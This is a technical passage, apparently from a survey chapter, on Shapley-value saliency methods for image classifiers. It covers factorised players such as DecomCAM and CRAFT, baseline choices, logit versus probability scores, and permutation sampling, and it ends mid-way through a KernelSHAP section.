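Large models have so many channels that one visual pattern may be spread over dozens of them. *DecomCAM* reduces them to a few factors before assigning any weights. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DecomCAM*, apply the method to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP has 2,048 activation maps of 7×7 cells in its last convolutional layer. With the default settings, the method works as follows:

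1. Compute each channel's Grad-CAM weight and multiply the activation map by it.
2. Keep the 100 maps with the largest weights.
3. Write each map as a row of 49 numbers, stack the rows into a matrix $S$, and compute its singular value decomposition $S = U \Sigma V^\top$.
4. Take the ten largest singular values and form $F = U_{10}^\top S$, where $U_{10}$ contains the matching ten columns of $U$. Each row of $F$ is a spatial pattern.
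5. Fold each pattern back into a 7×7 grid, enlarge it to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. This gives ten sub-maps $H_1, \dots, H_{10}$.

Singular value decomposition finds the single pattern that best reproduces all 100 maps when the pattern is scaled separately for each map. It then finds the pattern that best reproduces what is left, and so on. The patterns are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two of them cell by cell and summing the products gives zero.

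To weight the sub-maps, Yang and colleagues blur the whole photograph and then restore it where $H_q$ is high. The gain in the model's score over the fully blurred photograph is $\Delta y_q$, and a softmax over the ten gains gives the weights. The weights are not Shapley values, because each gain measures only what one sub-map adds to an empty coalition. The method therefore follows the addition rule and has the same double counting as Score-CAM.

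The benchmark results depend less on these weights than the description suggests. On ImageNetV2, a set of photographs with one labelled object each, Yang and colleagues compared boxes drawn around the bright parts of each map with boxes drawn around the objects. With a larger version of CLIP, DecomCAM scored 57.01% and Grad-CAM++ scored 46.23%. For this dataset they kept only one sub-map, and a softmax over a single number is always 1, so the gain came entirely from selecting and decomposing the channels.

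Some factors are also probably not meaningful parts of the object. On photographs with labelled parts, the first sub-map matched at least one part in 67.17% of cases under a strict box criterion and in all cases under a looser one. Yang and colleagues saw increasing noise from the third sub-map onwards.

There is also a mathematical reason for caution. The first pattern normally has no negative cells, because the method keeps channels with large positive weights and activations are not negative. Any pattern orthogonal to it must mix positive and negative cells, at least wherever the first pattern is active. Rescaling such a pattern to the range from 0 to 1 turns its zeros into intermediate values, so places where the pattern is absent look partly highlighted. Singular value decomposition also leaves each pattern's sign undetermined. Flipping the sign before rescaling swaps the bright and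 dark areas, and the published algorithm has no step that chooses the sign.

*Decom-CAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method by the same lead researchers, adds to the confusion over names. It multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell and decomposes all the channels instead of selecting some, so the two methods can produce different factors for the same image and model.

### What ten players cost

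Ten factors form $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ coalitions, so exact Shapley values would take 1,024 evaluations. Score-CAM takes about 2,048 on the same model, one for each channel. This saving disappears quickly as factors are added. With the 20 sub-maps that Yang and colleagues used for photographs with several objects, exact values would take about a million evaluations.

Anyone setting up this game has to decide how to treat everything outside the ten factors. DecomCAM drops 1,948 of the 2,048 channels, and the ten factors don't fully reproduce the other 100. One option is to keep this remainder in every coalition, so the shares add up only to what the factors contribute on top of it. Another is to treat the remainder as an eleventh player, which gives it its own share but doubles the number of evaluations to 2,048.

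The resulting values would be exact for the ten-player game, which is a different game from the one with 2,048 channels. Decomposition removes the sampling error, but it makes the values depend on how it divides the activations.

### Non-negative parts

A factor with negative cells is awkward as a player because a subset of the factors can then add up to negative activations, which a head placed after a ReLU never receives in normal use. Non-negative matrix factorisation avoids this by allowing only positive numbers and zeros.

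Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use it to find factors shared by many images. They collect images that the model assigns to one class, cut random crops from them, and average each channel over each crop. The result is a matrix $A$ with one row per crop and one column per channel. They then look for two smaller matrices with no negative entries that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2$$

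which is half the sum of the squared errors. Each column of $W$ is a mixture of channels, which they call a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. A concept has no location of its own, so a separate method such as Grad-CAM has to trace where it occurs in a given image.

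CRAFT ranks concepts by total Sobol indices, which come from the statistical study of how a function's output varies with its inputs. Fel and colleagues multiply each concept's strength by an independent random number between 0 and 1 and observe the output $Y$. If $M_i$ is the multiplier for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others, the index is

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

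This index is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every concept except $i$ is held fixed. Unlike a Shapley value, it counts each interaction in full for every concept involved. If the output is the product of two multipliers, each concept has an index of 4/7, and the two add up to 8/7. The Shapley value would give each concept half of the score. A variance also has no sign, so a concept that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it. With six concepts, exact Shapley values would need only 64 evaluations per image, so they would be feasible to compute here.

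Fel and colleagues tested whether such concepts help people predict a model's decisions. Participants saw the model's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its decisions on new images. For a model that distinguishes huskies from wolves, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as those who saw none, compared with 1.34 times for Grad-CAM. For kit foxes and red foxes, CRAFT's explanations did not help, with a ratio of 0.87.

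### What merging two players changes

The three-component cat game shows how much the grouping of components into players matters. We can treat A and B, which both recognise the face, as one player, F, and keep C, the tail, separate. The head, the image and the full score of 8 stay the same, with $v(F) = 6$, $v(C) = 0$ and $v(FC) = 8$. F contributes 6 when it arrives first and 8 when it arrives second, while C contributes 0 and 2 respectively.

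| Players | Share of the face | Share of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| F and C | 7 | 1 |

The change comes from the interaction among all three components. When this game is broken down into simple games, the set ABC has a coefficient of −2, and the members of a set share its coefficient equally. C gets a third of the −2 when there are three players and half when there are two, so its share falls by 1/3, from −2/3 to −1. Merging two players leaves the other shares unchanged if no interaction includes both of them and another player. With a linear head there are no interactions, so any regrouping of channels preserves the totals.

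The effect grows with the number of players. Suppose $m$ channels recognise the face and any one of them is enough. The tail counts unless it arrives before all of them, so its share is $2m/(m+1)$, which is 1 for a single face channel and 1.82 for ten. If the head needs all $m$ channels, the tail counts only when it arrives last, and its share is $2/(m+1)$, or 0.18 for ten channels. Splitting the face into more players can therefore raise or lower the tail's share. With ten channels the two cases differ tenfold, although in both the face is worth 6 and the tail adds 2.

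Using positions instead of channels as the players can have the same effect as merging channels. If A and B are active only in one cell and C only in another, the position values are 7 and 1.

### Dividing first and grouping afterwards

One can compute Shapley values for the channels and regroup them into factors later. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) look for groups of directions, or subspaces, in activation space that separate the parts of a model's reasoning. For one photograph of a basketball game, their four subspaces corresponded to the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

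They insert an extra step into the network that splits the activation vector $a$ into subspaces and adds the pieces back together:

$$a = \sum_k U_k U_k^\top a$$

The blocks $U_k$ together form an orthogonal matrix, so this step leaves the network's output unchanged. The blocks are chosen to capture large contributions to the output, whereas ordinary decomposition selects only for large variation in the activations.

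Their formula for a subspace's contribution doesn't fit the Shapley value, so they estimate Shapley values for whole activation maps by sampling, then divide each map's value among the subspaces in proportion to their contributions to the map's total activation. This preserves the overall total, but the results are not the Shapley values of a game with subspaces as players. In the cat game, a subspace that contains exactly A and B would receive 6.67 this way, while its Shapley value in the game between the two subspaces is 7.

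Chormai and colleagues tested their subspaces by removing the image patches that the four partial explanations highlighted and measuring how quickly the network's score fell. With Shapley sampling on one version of VGG16, a single undivided explanation scored 5.54, where lower is better. Four random subspaces scored 2.96 and the learned ones 2.52, with error bars of up to 0.25, so most of the improvement came from having four parts rather than from how they were chosen. Subspaces built from channels that match human-named concepts scored 3.30, worse than the random ones. But the Shapley tests used only ten images per class, and with another attribution method the learned subspaces had a much larger advantage, scoring 2.81 against 4.07 for random ones.

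### A place and a channel at once

*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (Ma, Yang and Townsend, October 2026) proposes making each combination of a place and a channel a player. The method is for satellite images, and the channels are the bands of light recorded in the input, not channels inside the network. Near-infrared light may reveal vegetation in one part of an image and be irrelevant in another, which a single weight per band can't express.

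An 8×8 grid with six bands has 384 such players, too many for exact values. Ma and colleagues replace the one large game with 64 small ones. For each grid cell $g$, they keep the rest of the image as it is and divide the effect of that cell among its six bands. If $v(N)$ is the score with everything present and $S_g$ contains all the players in cell $g$, the shares satisfy

$$\sum_c \Phi(g, c) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S_g)$$

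This is an ordinary Shapley division within each cell and the removal rule between cells. If either of two cells alone provides enough evidence for a face, both receive zero, for the same reason that Ablation-CAM misses the face in the cat game. If both cells are necessary for a score of 1, each receives 1 and the total is 2. Ma and colleagues prove that no rule can both match every cell's removal effect and always divide the full score exactly.

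A single game with all 384 players isn't a neutral alternative, because dividing a place into bands can change its total share. Suppose the score is 1 only when there is evidence at two places, the first with two bands and the second with one. Each place receives 1/2 when the places are the players. With the bands as players, the first place receives 2/3 in total if it needs both bands, and 1/3 if either is enough.

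The Owen value, from 1977, prevents this by averaging only over orders in which the members of a group arrive together. In the cat game with A and B as a group, it drops the two orders in which C arrives between them. A and B then receive 3.5 each and C receives 1, so the face's total is 7, the same as when it is one player. This makes the division consistent for a given grouping, which someone still has to choose.

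On images of burn scars, Ma and colleagues' method needed at most 4,480 evaluations per image, compared with 76,800 for their estimate of the Owen value. Six bands form only 64 coalitions, so exact values for all 64 cells would have needed 4,096 evaluations, slightly fewer than their sampling maximum. Their method also scored better when they deleted the highest-ranked players first, with an area under the score curve of 0.155 (lower is better), compared with 0.210 for KernelSHAP, which estimates the game with all 384 players. Deletion starts from the intact image, as their small games do, so the test somewhat favours their method.

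### Is any division privileged?

Channels are the best candidates for the network's own units, because each has its own filter and ReLU acts on each one separately. But the extra step that Chormai and colleagues insert expresses the same activations in a completely different set of directions without changing the output. The Shapley values of those directions can differ from the channels' values even though the model computes the same function.

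The position grid depends on the number of pooling layers, not on the objects in a photograph. When a cat is closer to the camera, it covers more cells, so its face consists of more players, and that alone can change the tail's share.

Decomposition does not settle which components should be the players either. Non-negative factorisation generally has several solutions, as Fel and colleagues note, and the usual algorithms find only a local optimum. Singular value decomposition is unique apart from signs when the singular values differ, but only because it requires orthogonal patterns, and there is no reason to expect the patterns for an ear and an eye to be orthogonal.

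How finely to divide the concepts is also an open question. Fel and colleagues let users split an unclear concept into smaller ones using activations from an earlier layer. When participants were asked whether an image crop fitted better with the original concept or with one of its parts, they chose the part about three times out of four. People may find the smaller concepts more coherent, but each split can change the Shapley values of the other concepts.

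The choice of players therefore has to depend on the question the saliency map is meant to answer. Positions or regions suit a radiologist who wants to know which part of an X-ray mattered, while someone checking whether a model relies on a particular texture needs channels or factors. The shares are fair only relative to the chosen players, so a reader has to know what the other players were to interpret any one weight.

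## What it means for a component to be absent, and which score is shared out

The Shapley formula needs a worth $v(S)$ for every coalition, and a trained network doesn't define one. Defining it requires choosing a baseline and a score. The baseline replaces whatever is absent, because a convolutional network can't run on an image with a hole in it or on a layer with a channel missing. The score is the number used as the worth, chosen from the several that the network returns.

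*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) makes both choices in one formula. If $x_S$ is the image with a fixed baseline in place of everything outside $S$, the worth is the logit of the target class $y$:

$$v(S) = [f(x_S)]_y$$

The class stays the same for every coalition, even if the network would classify the masked image as something else.

### Zeros, averages and painted-over pixels

Jung and Oh set every cell of an absent activation map to zero because a map of zeros adds nothing to the weighted sum that forms the saliency map. That is true, but the game depends on how the head responds to the zeros. A better argument is that after a ReLU, a channel is zero wherever its filter doesn't detect its pattern, so zeroing the channel imitates an image without that pattern.

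Zheng and colleagues treat positions as the players and fill absent positions with the average of the whole feature map. This can change the shares a great deal. In the two-channel layer from the previous section, a zero baseline gave the left position 5 and the right 1. If we instead fill absent positions with each channel's average, which is 2 for channel 1 and 1 for channel 2, an absent position contributes 3. The left position then gets $5 - 3 = 2$ and the right gets $1 - 3 = -2$.

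These shares add up to zero because replacing every position with the channel's average leaves the channel's total unchanged, so $v(\varnothing) = v(N)$. The same happens in any network whose head starts by averaging each activation map, such as a ResNet. The resulting map shows which positions have more evidence than average, whereas a map made with the zero baseline shows how much evidence each position adds.

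When the players are image regions, the usual fillings are black, grey, blurred or inpainted pixels:

- Black pixels can be evidence themselves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that a black baseline confuses being important with not being black. If a cat is already pure black, painting it black changes nothing, so its regions get zero however much the classifier relies on them.
- The average ImageNet image is a uniform grey, which is unlike almost any photograph.
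- A blurred copy keeps colours and coarse shapes, so the region is only partly absent.
- Inpainting uses a second model to generate plausible content from the surroundings. If most of a cat is visible, that model may redraw the very ear under test.

Some kinds of image have a more natural baseline. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) fills absent parts of a CT scan with −1024, the value for air on the scanner's density scale. This doesn't add false dense tissue, but a block of air in the middle of an organ is still unlike a normal scan.

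### A black image with a benign diagnosis

Only one of the $2^n$ coalitions, the full one, is a real image. The others mix the image with the baseline. Since all coalition sizes count equally, about half the components are absent on average.

Removing components inside the network can also give the head inputs unlike those it was trained on. Channels that respond to fur, ears and whiskers tend to be active together, so zeroing a random half of them can produce a combination that no photograph would. Zeroing a position leaves a hole among neighbours that depend on many of the same pixels, while filling it with an average creates a flat patch. Training puts little constraint on the head's output for such inputs, yet these outputs determine most of the Shapley value.

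Kong, Gong and Wang (2024), in *LCE*, divide each breast ultrasound image into segments and use Shapley values to find the ones that matter most for a ResNet-50's diagnosis. When they used black for absent segments, the classifier diagnosed an entirely black image as benign with 96% probability. Benign cases make up 56% of the public dataset in the study, so class frequency alone wouldn't explain such a high probability. They point out that benign tumours look much like the black blocks. Blacking out a segment may therefore add evidence for a benign tumour.

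The effect on the shares can be large. Suppose the classifier gives a real image a 98% probability of being benign. The segments then share only 2 percentage points, and the segment with the tumour may get almost nothing.

Kong and colleagues replaced the black pixels with random ones that match the dataset's mean and variance. This noise doesn't look like a tumour, but nor does it resemble an ultrasound image. One evaluation of $v(\varnothing)$ would show whether the classifier also strongly prefers some class on pure noise.

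*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that predict the solutions of physical equations, recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution, because changing the baseline changes what the attribution measures, and the resulting maps need not correlate. In its tests, switching between a zero and a mean baseline made little difference to faithfulness. But the tests used separate reference values for each baseline, so they don't show that the two maps agreed.

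### Filling the gap with likely values

Another approach is to fill the gap with values that fit what is still visible. Researchers call this kind of worth function on-manifold, where the manifold is the part of input space that real data occupy. A worth function with a fixed baseline is off-manifold. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, compare the two. With $x'$ for the baseline and $\bar S$ for the absent features,

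$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S;\, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

The second formula averages the model's output over plausible appearances of the absent part. It can give credit to a feature that has no effect on the model (discussed in the section on fairness). It is also hard to compute, and the shortcuts cause other problems.

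One shortcut averages the model's output over all images in the dataset that match $x$ exactly on $S$. If the features have continuous values, usually no other image matches $x$ on even one of them. Every non-empty coalition is then worth $f(x)$, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Each feature is equally likely to be first, so they all get the same share, whatever the model does.

A second shortcut is to train a surrogate network to predict the original model's output from masked inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that the surrogate with the lowest possible training error reproduces the exact-match average, so a flexible enough network can have the same fault.

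The third option is to sample likely values for the missing components, which requires 10 to 100 model evaluations per coalition instead of one. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses a version of this that takes the missing values from the training examples most similar to the visible part.

Yeh and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the fixed baseline but multiplies the model's output by the estimated probability density $p$ of the mixed input:

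$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S})$$

Unrealistic mixtures then count for very little. Estimating $p$ takes only a classifier that separates real images from masked ones. On 50 ImageNet classes with one graphics card, training this classifier took about 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for the surrogate network. Computing the Shapley values with only ten random orders took about 1,800 seconds per image for any of the three methods. The sampling option would take 10 to 100 times as long, or 5 to 50 hours per image, and Yeh and colleagues left it out of the image experiments.

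They then removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured the area under the curve of the model's output, where lower is better. The fixed baseline scored 0.504, the density-weighted version 0.549 and the surrogate 0.556. The test covered only 50 images, and it masks pixels too, so its results also depend on how they are filled. The density-weighted version did best when the test tracked the product of output and density, but that product is the quantity it shares out. Its shares therefore no longer add up to a difference in the model's score, and a region can receive credit just for making the image look typical.

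Density weighting has a clearer advantage against manipulation. Yeh and colleagues trained an income predictor with a deliberate bias on sex. They then retrained it so that sex had the opposite effect on predictions for unrealistic inputs, while predictions for over 99% of the test cases stayed the same. With the fixed baseline, the average Shapley value of sex changed from positive to negative because of the model's behaviour on those unrealistic inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would hardly ever include. The value fell by more than half with the on-manifold methods and only slightly with density weighting.

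### Removing tokens from a vision transformer

Vision transformers can leave out a region without filling it in. They divide an image into patches, often of 16×16 pixels, and turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. The attention layers, which exchange information between tokens, can take any number of them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) therefore deletes the tokens of an absent region and runs the network on the rest. The paper uses the term "missingness bias" for the distortion that replacement pixels cause.

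Removing tokens probably still introduces some missingness bias, although *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes it as free of any. A transformer trained on all 196 tokens of every image gets an unfamiliar input when only 20 remain, even though none of them contains invented pixels.

In *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) used token removal to estimate Shapley values for the patches of 1,000 images, then added the highest-ranked patches to an empty image. With 4% of the patches, about eight, the network classified 25% of the images correctly, compared with 2% for patches ranked by Grad-CAM. A search that repeatedly added whichever patch raised the score most reached 90%. The patches with the highest Shapley values often duplicate one another, like the two face maps in the cat game,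 even when removal introduces no false pixels.

Token removal works for image regions but not for channels, because every token has a value for every channel. Tokens also have to be removed at the start of the network, because by the last layers attention has copied information from each patch into the others, and deleting a token there leaves those copies behind.

### Logit, probability and log-probability

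The second choice is the score. Jung and Oh divide the logit of the target class, while Zheng and colleagues divide its probability. A third candidate is the log-probability,

$$\ln p^c = y^c - \ln \sum_j \exp(y^j)$$

For the correct class, the log-probability $\ln p^c$ is the negative of the loss that classifiers usually minimise in training. Sumiyasu and colleagues describe a fourth score, the log-odds $\ln\frac{p^c}{1 - p^c}$, as typical in game-theoretic work on image classifiers.

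Lerma and Lucas (2023) identify a weakness of the logit in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount varies from image to image. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image but produce very different logit maps. In a cooperative game whose worth is the target logit, a component that raises all 1,000 logits by 5 gets a share of 5, although it has no effect on the classification. If the worth is a probability, the component is a null player and gets zero.

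Probabilities have the opposite problem, because they level off. With two classes, raising the target's lead over the other logit from 0 to 3 takes its probability from 0.50 to 0.95, but raising the lead from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.05. The same increase in the lead therefore gets much more credit when the two logits are close.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of components. In an invented example, a network distinguishes cats from dogs using two components, fur and pointed ears. Fur adds 4 to the "cat" logit and 3 to the "dog" logit. Ears add 2 to "cat" and nothing to "dog".

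| Present | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fur | 4 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Ears | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Both | 6 | 3 | 0.95 |

Fur raises the probability by 0.23 if it arrives first and by 0.07 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The same calculation for each score gives:

| Score for "cat" | Fur | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 |
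| Probability | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Log-probability | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 2 |

Fur accounts for most of the "cat" logit, but ears account for most of the difference between the "cat" and "dog" logits. With two classes, this difference is the log-odds of "cat", so each component's share of the log-odds is its effect on the difference.

Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities in general and logits for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish. They also found Grad-CAM software that uses probabilities, although the original method uses logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse. CAM methods tended to do better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path from a baseline did better with logits.

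### A probability map subtracts the other classes

For Grad-CAM, there is an exact relation between the two kinds of map. Let $E_c$ be the map for the logit of class $c$ before the final ReLU, and $E_c^{\text{prob}}$ the corresponding map for the probability. The softmax function has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^c} = p^c(1 - p^c), \qquad \frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^k} = -p^c p^k \quad (k \neq c)$$

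By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to an activation map $A$ is

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A} = p^c(1 - p^c)\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \frac{\partial y^k}{\partial A}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $1 - p^c$ is the sum of the other classes' probabilities. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A} = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - \frac{\partial y^k}{\partial A}\right)$$

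Grad-CAM's averaging and weighted sum both preserve sums and multiples, so the same relation holds for the finished maps:

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \,(E_c - E_k)$$

This is a theorem from Cai, and it holds for any layer and for other CAM methods that process gradients linearly. The middle lines of the published proof subtract in the wrong order, but the final formula is correct.

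The formula explains why probability maps can separate objects better. In Cai's example, a photograph shows a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer. In the probability map, the "boxer" map is subtracted, which removes that highlight. In the fur and ears example, if each component is a single cell with an activation of 1, the "cat" map is 4 for fur and 2 for ears, and the "dog" map is 3 for fur and 0 for ears. Subtracting leaves 1 for fur and 2 for ears, so ears rank first.

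An earlier paper, *Why Not Other Classes?*, found that back-propagating from the probability produces a weighted contrast between classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) observes that the earlier paper judged its maps by their effect on the probability, so it seems obvious that maps computed from the probability would do better than those computed from the logit.

### Near-certain predictions and the ReST score

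The theorem also implies that a probability map fails when the network is nearly certain of class $c$. The weights $p^k$ of the other classes add up to $1 - p^c$, so the whole map shrinks towards zero as $p^c$ approaches 1. Cai shows a photograph that a ResNet-18 classifies as an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The logit map highlights the animal, but the probability map doesn't.

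In exact arithmetic, rescaling the map for display would undo the shrinkage. But networks usually compute with about seven significant digits, so such a probability rounds to exactly 1. The factor $1 - p^c$ then becomes zero, and the target class's own map drops out of the sum.

Taking the logarithm doesn't help. The gradient of $\ln p^c$ is the gradient of $p^c$ divided by $p^c$, so the log-probability map is

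$$E_c^{\log} = \sum_{k \neq c} p^k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

For a given image, this map is the probability map times a constant, so it vanishes in the same way. This is also why Lerma and Lucas could barely see a difference between the two when they tried both with Grad-CAM.

Shapley values estimated from coalitions don't vanish like this, because they must add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. A component whose removal from the full image has no visible effect on the probability can still matter a great deal in smaller coalitions.

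For gradient-based maps, Cai proposes a score called ReST, short for Residual Softmax Target-Class, which is also the score that ShapleyCAM uses. It adds the logit to the log-probability:

$$U_{\text{ReST}} = y^c + \ln p^c, \qquad E_c^{\text{ReST}} = E_c + \sum_{k \neq c} p^k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

The first term keeps the map from vanishing, and the second subtracts the contribution of other classes. This correction is strong only when other classes have a substantial probability. When the network is nearly certain, the second term almost disappears and ReST gives nearly the same map as the logit, including anything in it that belongs to another object. In the fur and ears example, with "cat" at a probability of 0.95, the ReST map is (4.05, 2.09), hardly different from the logit map.

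In Cai's comparison on a ResNet-18, keeping only the regions that the map highlighted lowered the target's probability by an average of 18.7% with ReST, 30.2% with the logit and 32.6% with the probability. But the ReST maps also highlighted more of the image, which by itself helps preserve the prediction. On a combined measure that penalises large maps, the logit scored highest, at 77.8, followed by ReST at 77.2 and the probability at 76.4.

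ReST also keeps the weakness that Lerma and Lucas found in the logit, since adding 5 to every logit raises the ReST score by 5. Its equal weighting of the logit and the log-probability is also arbitrary. By the linearity axiom, a component's Shapley value for ReST is the sum of its values for these two parts, which gives 4.23 for fur and 2.42 for ears. Counting the log-probability twenty times instead of once would give 8.6 for fur and 10.3 for ears, which puts ears first, and both divisions satisfy all four Shapley axioms.

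## Estimating the weights by sampling coalitions

The players, the baseline and the score determine every coalition's worth, but there are far too many coalitions to evaluate them all. Since the Shapley value is an average, a random sample can estimate it. The methods differ in which coalitions they sample and in how much information they extract from each one.

### Permutation sampling

The simplest method draws orders of arrival at random. Castro, Gómez and Tejada proposed it for cooperative games in general in 2009, and Rozemberczki and colleagues give it as a short algorithm:

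1. Draw an order of the players, with every order equally likely.
2. Start from the empty coalition and add the players one at a time in that order.
3. After each addition, evaluate the worth and record how much it rose or fell. This is the new player's gain.
4. Repeat for $m$ orders and average each player's gains.

The three-component cat game from the section on fairness has exact values of 3.33 for A, 3.33 for B and 1.33 for C. Suppose we draw the orders C, A, B and B, C, A. In the first, A gains 8 and the others gain nothing. In the second, B gains 6, C gains 2 and A gains nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives estimates of 4 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C.

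These numbers are off, but the method is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over repeated runs. A random order is equally likely to be any of the six, so A's expected gain is its average gain over all six, which is its Shapley value. Even an estimate from a single random order is therefore unbiased.

The estimates also add up to exactly 8. In each order, every worth between $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$ is added once and subtracted once, so the gains add up to the full score. Estimates from any sample of orders therefore satisfy efficiency exactly, and they also satisfy the null-player axiom. Symmetry holds only on average. This sample gave A and B estimates of 4 and 3, although they are interchangeable.

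A's gain is 6, 6, 0, 0, 8 or 0, depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 3.40. Averaging $m$ independent orders divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{m}$, so with 100 orders the typical error is 0.34, about a tenth of A's value. Reducing the error by another factor of ten takes 10,000 orders.

There are several ways to calculate how many orders are needed for A's estimate to be within 1 of the exact value with 95% probability. Castro and colleagues used the central limit theorem, which gives 45 orders but is only an approximation for finite samples. Maleki and colleagues later derived bounds that hold for any number of orders. The bound based on the variance of the gains requires 232 orders, and the one based on their range, from 0 to 8, requires 119. For a real network, the variance is unknown in advance, but the sampled gains provide an estimate.

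### Pairing each order with its reverse

A cheap improvement is to run each order backwards as well. Statisticians call this antithetic sampling. In the cat game there are three possible pairs:

| Order and its reverse | A's two gains | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 6 and 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 6 and 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 0 and 8 | 4 |

The average of a pair has a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 2.40 for the average of two independent orders. It would take 52 independent orders to match the standard deviation of a single pair.

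A's gain varies mostly with whether B comes before A. If B comes before A in one order, it comes after A in the reverse, so A is credited with the face exactly once in each pair of orders. Beyond that, the gain varies only with whether the tail is already present, which raises it from 6 to 8.

The same reasoning applies to any interaction between two players. Its effect counts toward whichever player arrives second, so averaging an order with its reverse splits the effect equally, as the Shapley value does. One order and its reverse therefore give every Shapley value exactly in a game with no interactions among three or more players. The cat game has a three-way interaction of −2, which counts toward the last player to arrive. Averaging an order with its reverse assigns −1 to each of the two players at the ends and 0 to the one in the middle, while the Shapley value assigns −2/3 to each player.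 This difference accounts for all of the remaining error.

Pairing each order with its reverse can also make the estimates less precise. Suppose the score is 1 when at least two of three activation maps are present, and 0 otherwise. The second map added raises the score by 1, and the same map is second in the reverse order, so the reverse order adds no information. The estimate of a map's Shapley value from one pair then has a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.33 from two independent orders.

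Another way to reduce the error is stratified sampling, which divides the orders into groups with similar gains and samples from each. A always gains 6 when it arrives first and nothing when it arrives last, so only its gains in second place vary. Sampling each of the three places equally often lowers the standard deviation per order from 3.40 to 2.31, a much smaller improvement than pairing gives in this game.

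### What the orders cost

Each order of $n$ players takes $n - 1$ new evaluations, since all orders share $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$. The total number of evaluations is roughly the number of orders times the number of players. A reversed order takes as many evaluations as a new one, because its coalitions are the complements of those in the original order.

When the players are channels or positions, each evaluation reruns only the head. In VGG16, the head needs about 124 million multiplications and the convolutional layers need about 15 billion, so each evaluation takes less than 1% of the multiplications it would take if the players were image regions.

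Jung and Oh use permutation sampling for SHAP-CAM, whose players are the 512 channels. At a thousand evaluations of the head per second, one image takes:

| Orders | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 511 | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 | 5,100 | 5 seconds |
| 100 | 51,000 | 51 seconds |
| 10,000 | 5.1 million | 85 minutes |

They call averaging over many orders impractical for everyday use. But they needed near-exact values to test faster methods against, so they averaged over 10,000 orders per image, on 500 images from each of three datasets. This took about 2.6 billion evaluations per dataset.

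The running time of Shap-CAM, whose players are the 196 positions, is harder to determine. Zheng and colleagues define $m$ as the number of sampled orders and give the complexity as $O(mn)$, but they set the "sampling number" to 10,000 without saying whether it counts orders or evaluations. Their definition of $m$ suggests orders, which would require 1.95 million evaluations per image, or about 33 minutes at the same rate. If it counts evaluations, 10,000 covers only 51 orders and takes 10 seconds.

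The two readings differ by a factor of 14 in sampling error. Consider an extreme case in which the probability jumps from 0 to 1 once a certain number of positions are present, regardless of which ones. Every position has a Shapley value of 1/196, or about 0.005, but in any one order a single position gets the entire gain. After 51 orders, at least 145 of the 196 positions would still have an estimate of zero, and the map would be mostly noise. After 10,000 orders, the standard error would be 0.0007, small enough to show that the positions are equal. Real networks spread their gains more evenly, but a reader still needs to know how many orders the method sampled.

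### KernelSHAP: the values as a regression

Permutation sampling uses each evaluation for at most two players, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next, so with 512 channels, 51,000 evaluations yield only 100 gains per channel. Regression can use every evaluation to estimate every player's Shapley value.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, approximates the game by a linear function in which each player adds a fixed amount $\phi_i$ whenever it is present. It chooses the amounts that minimise

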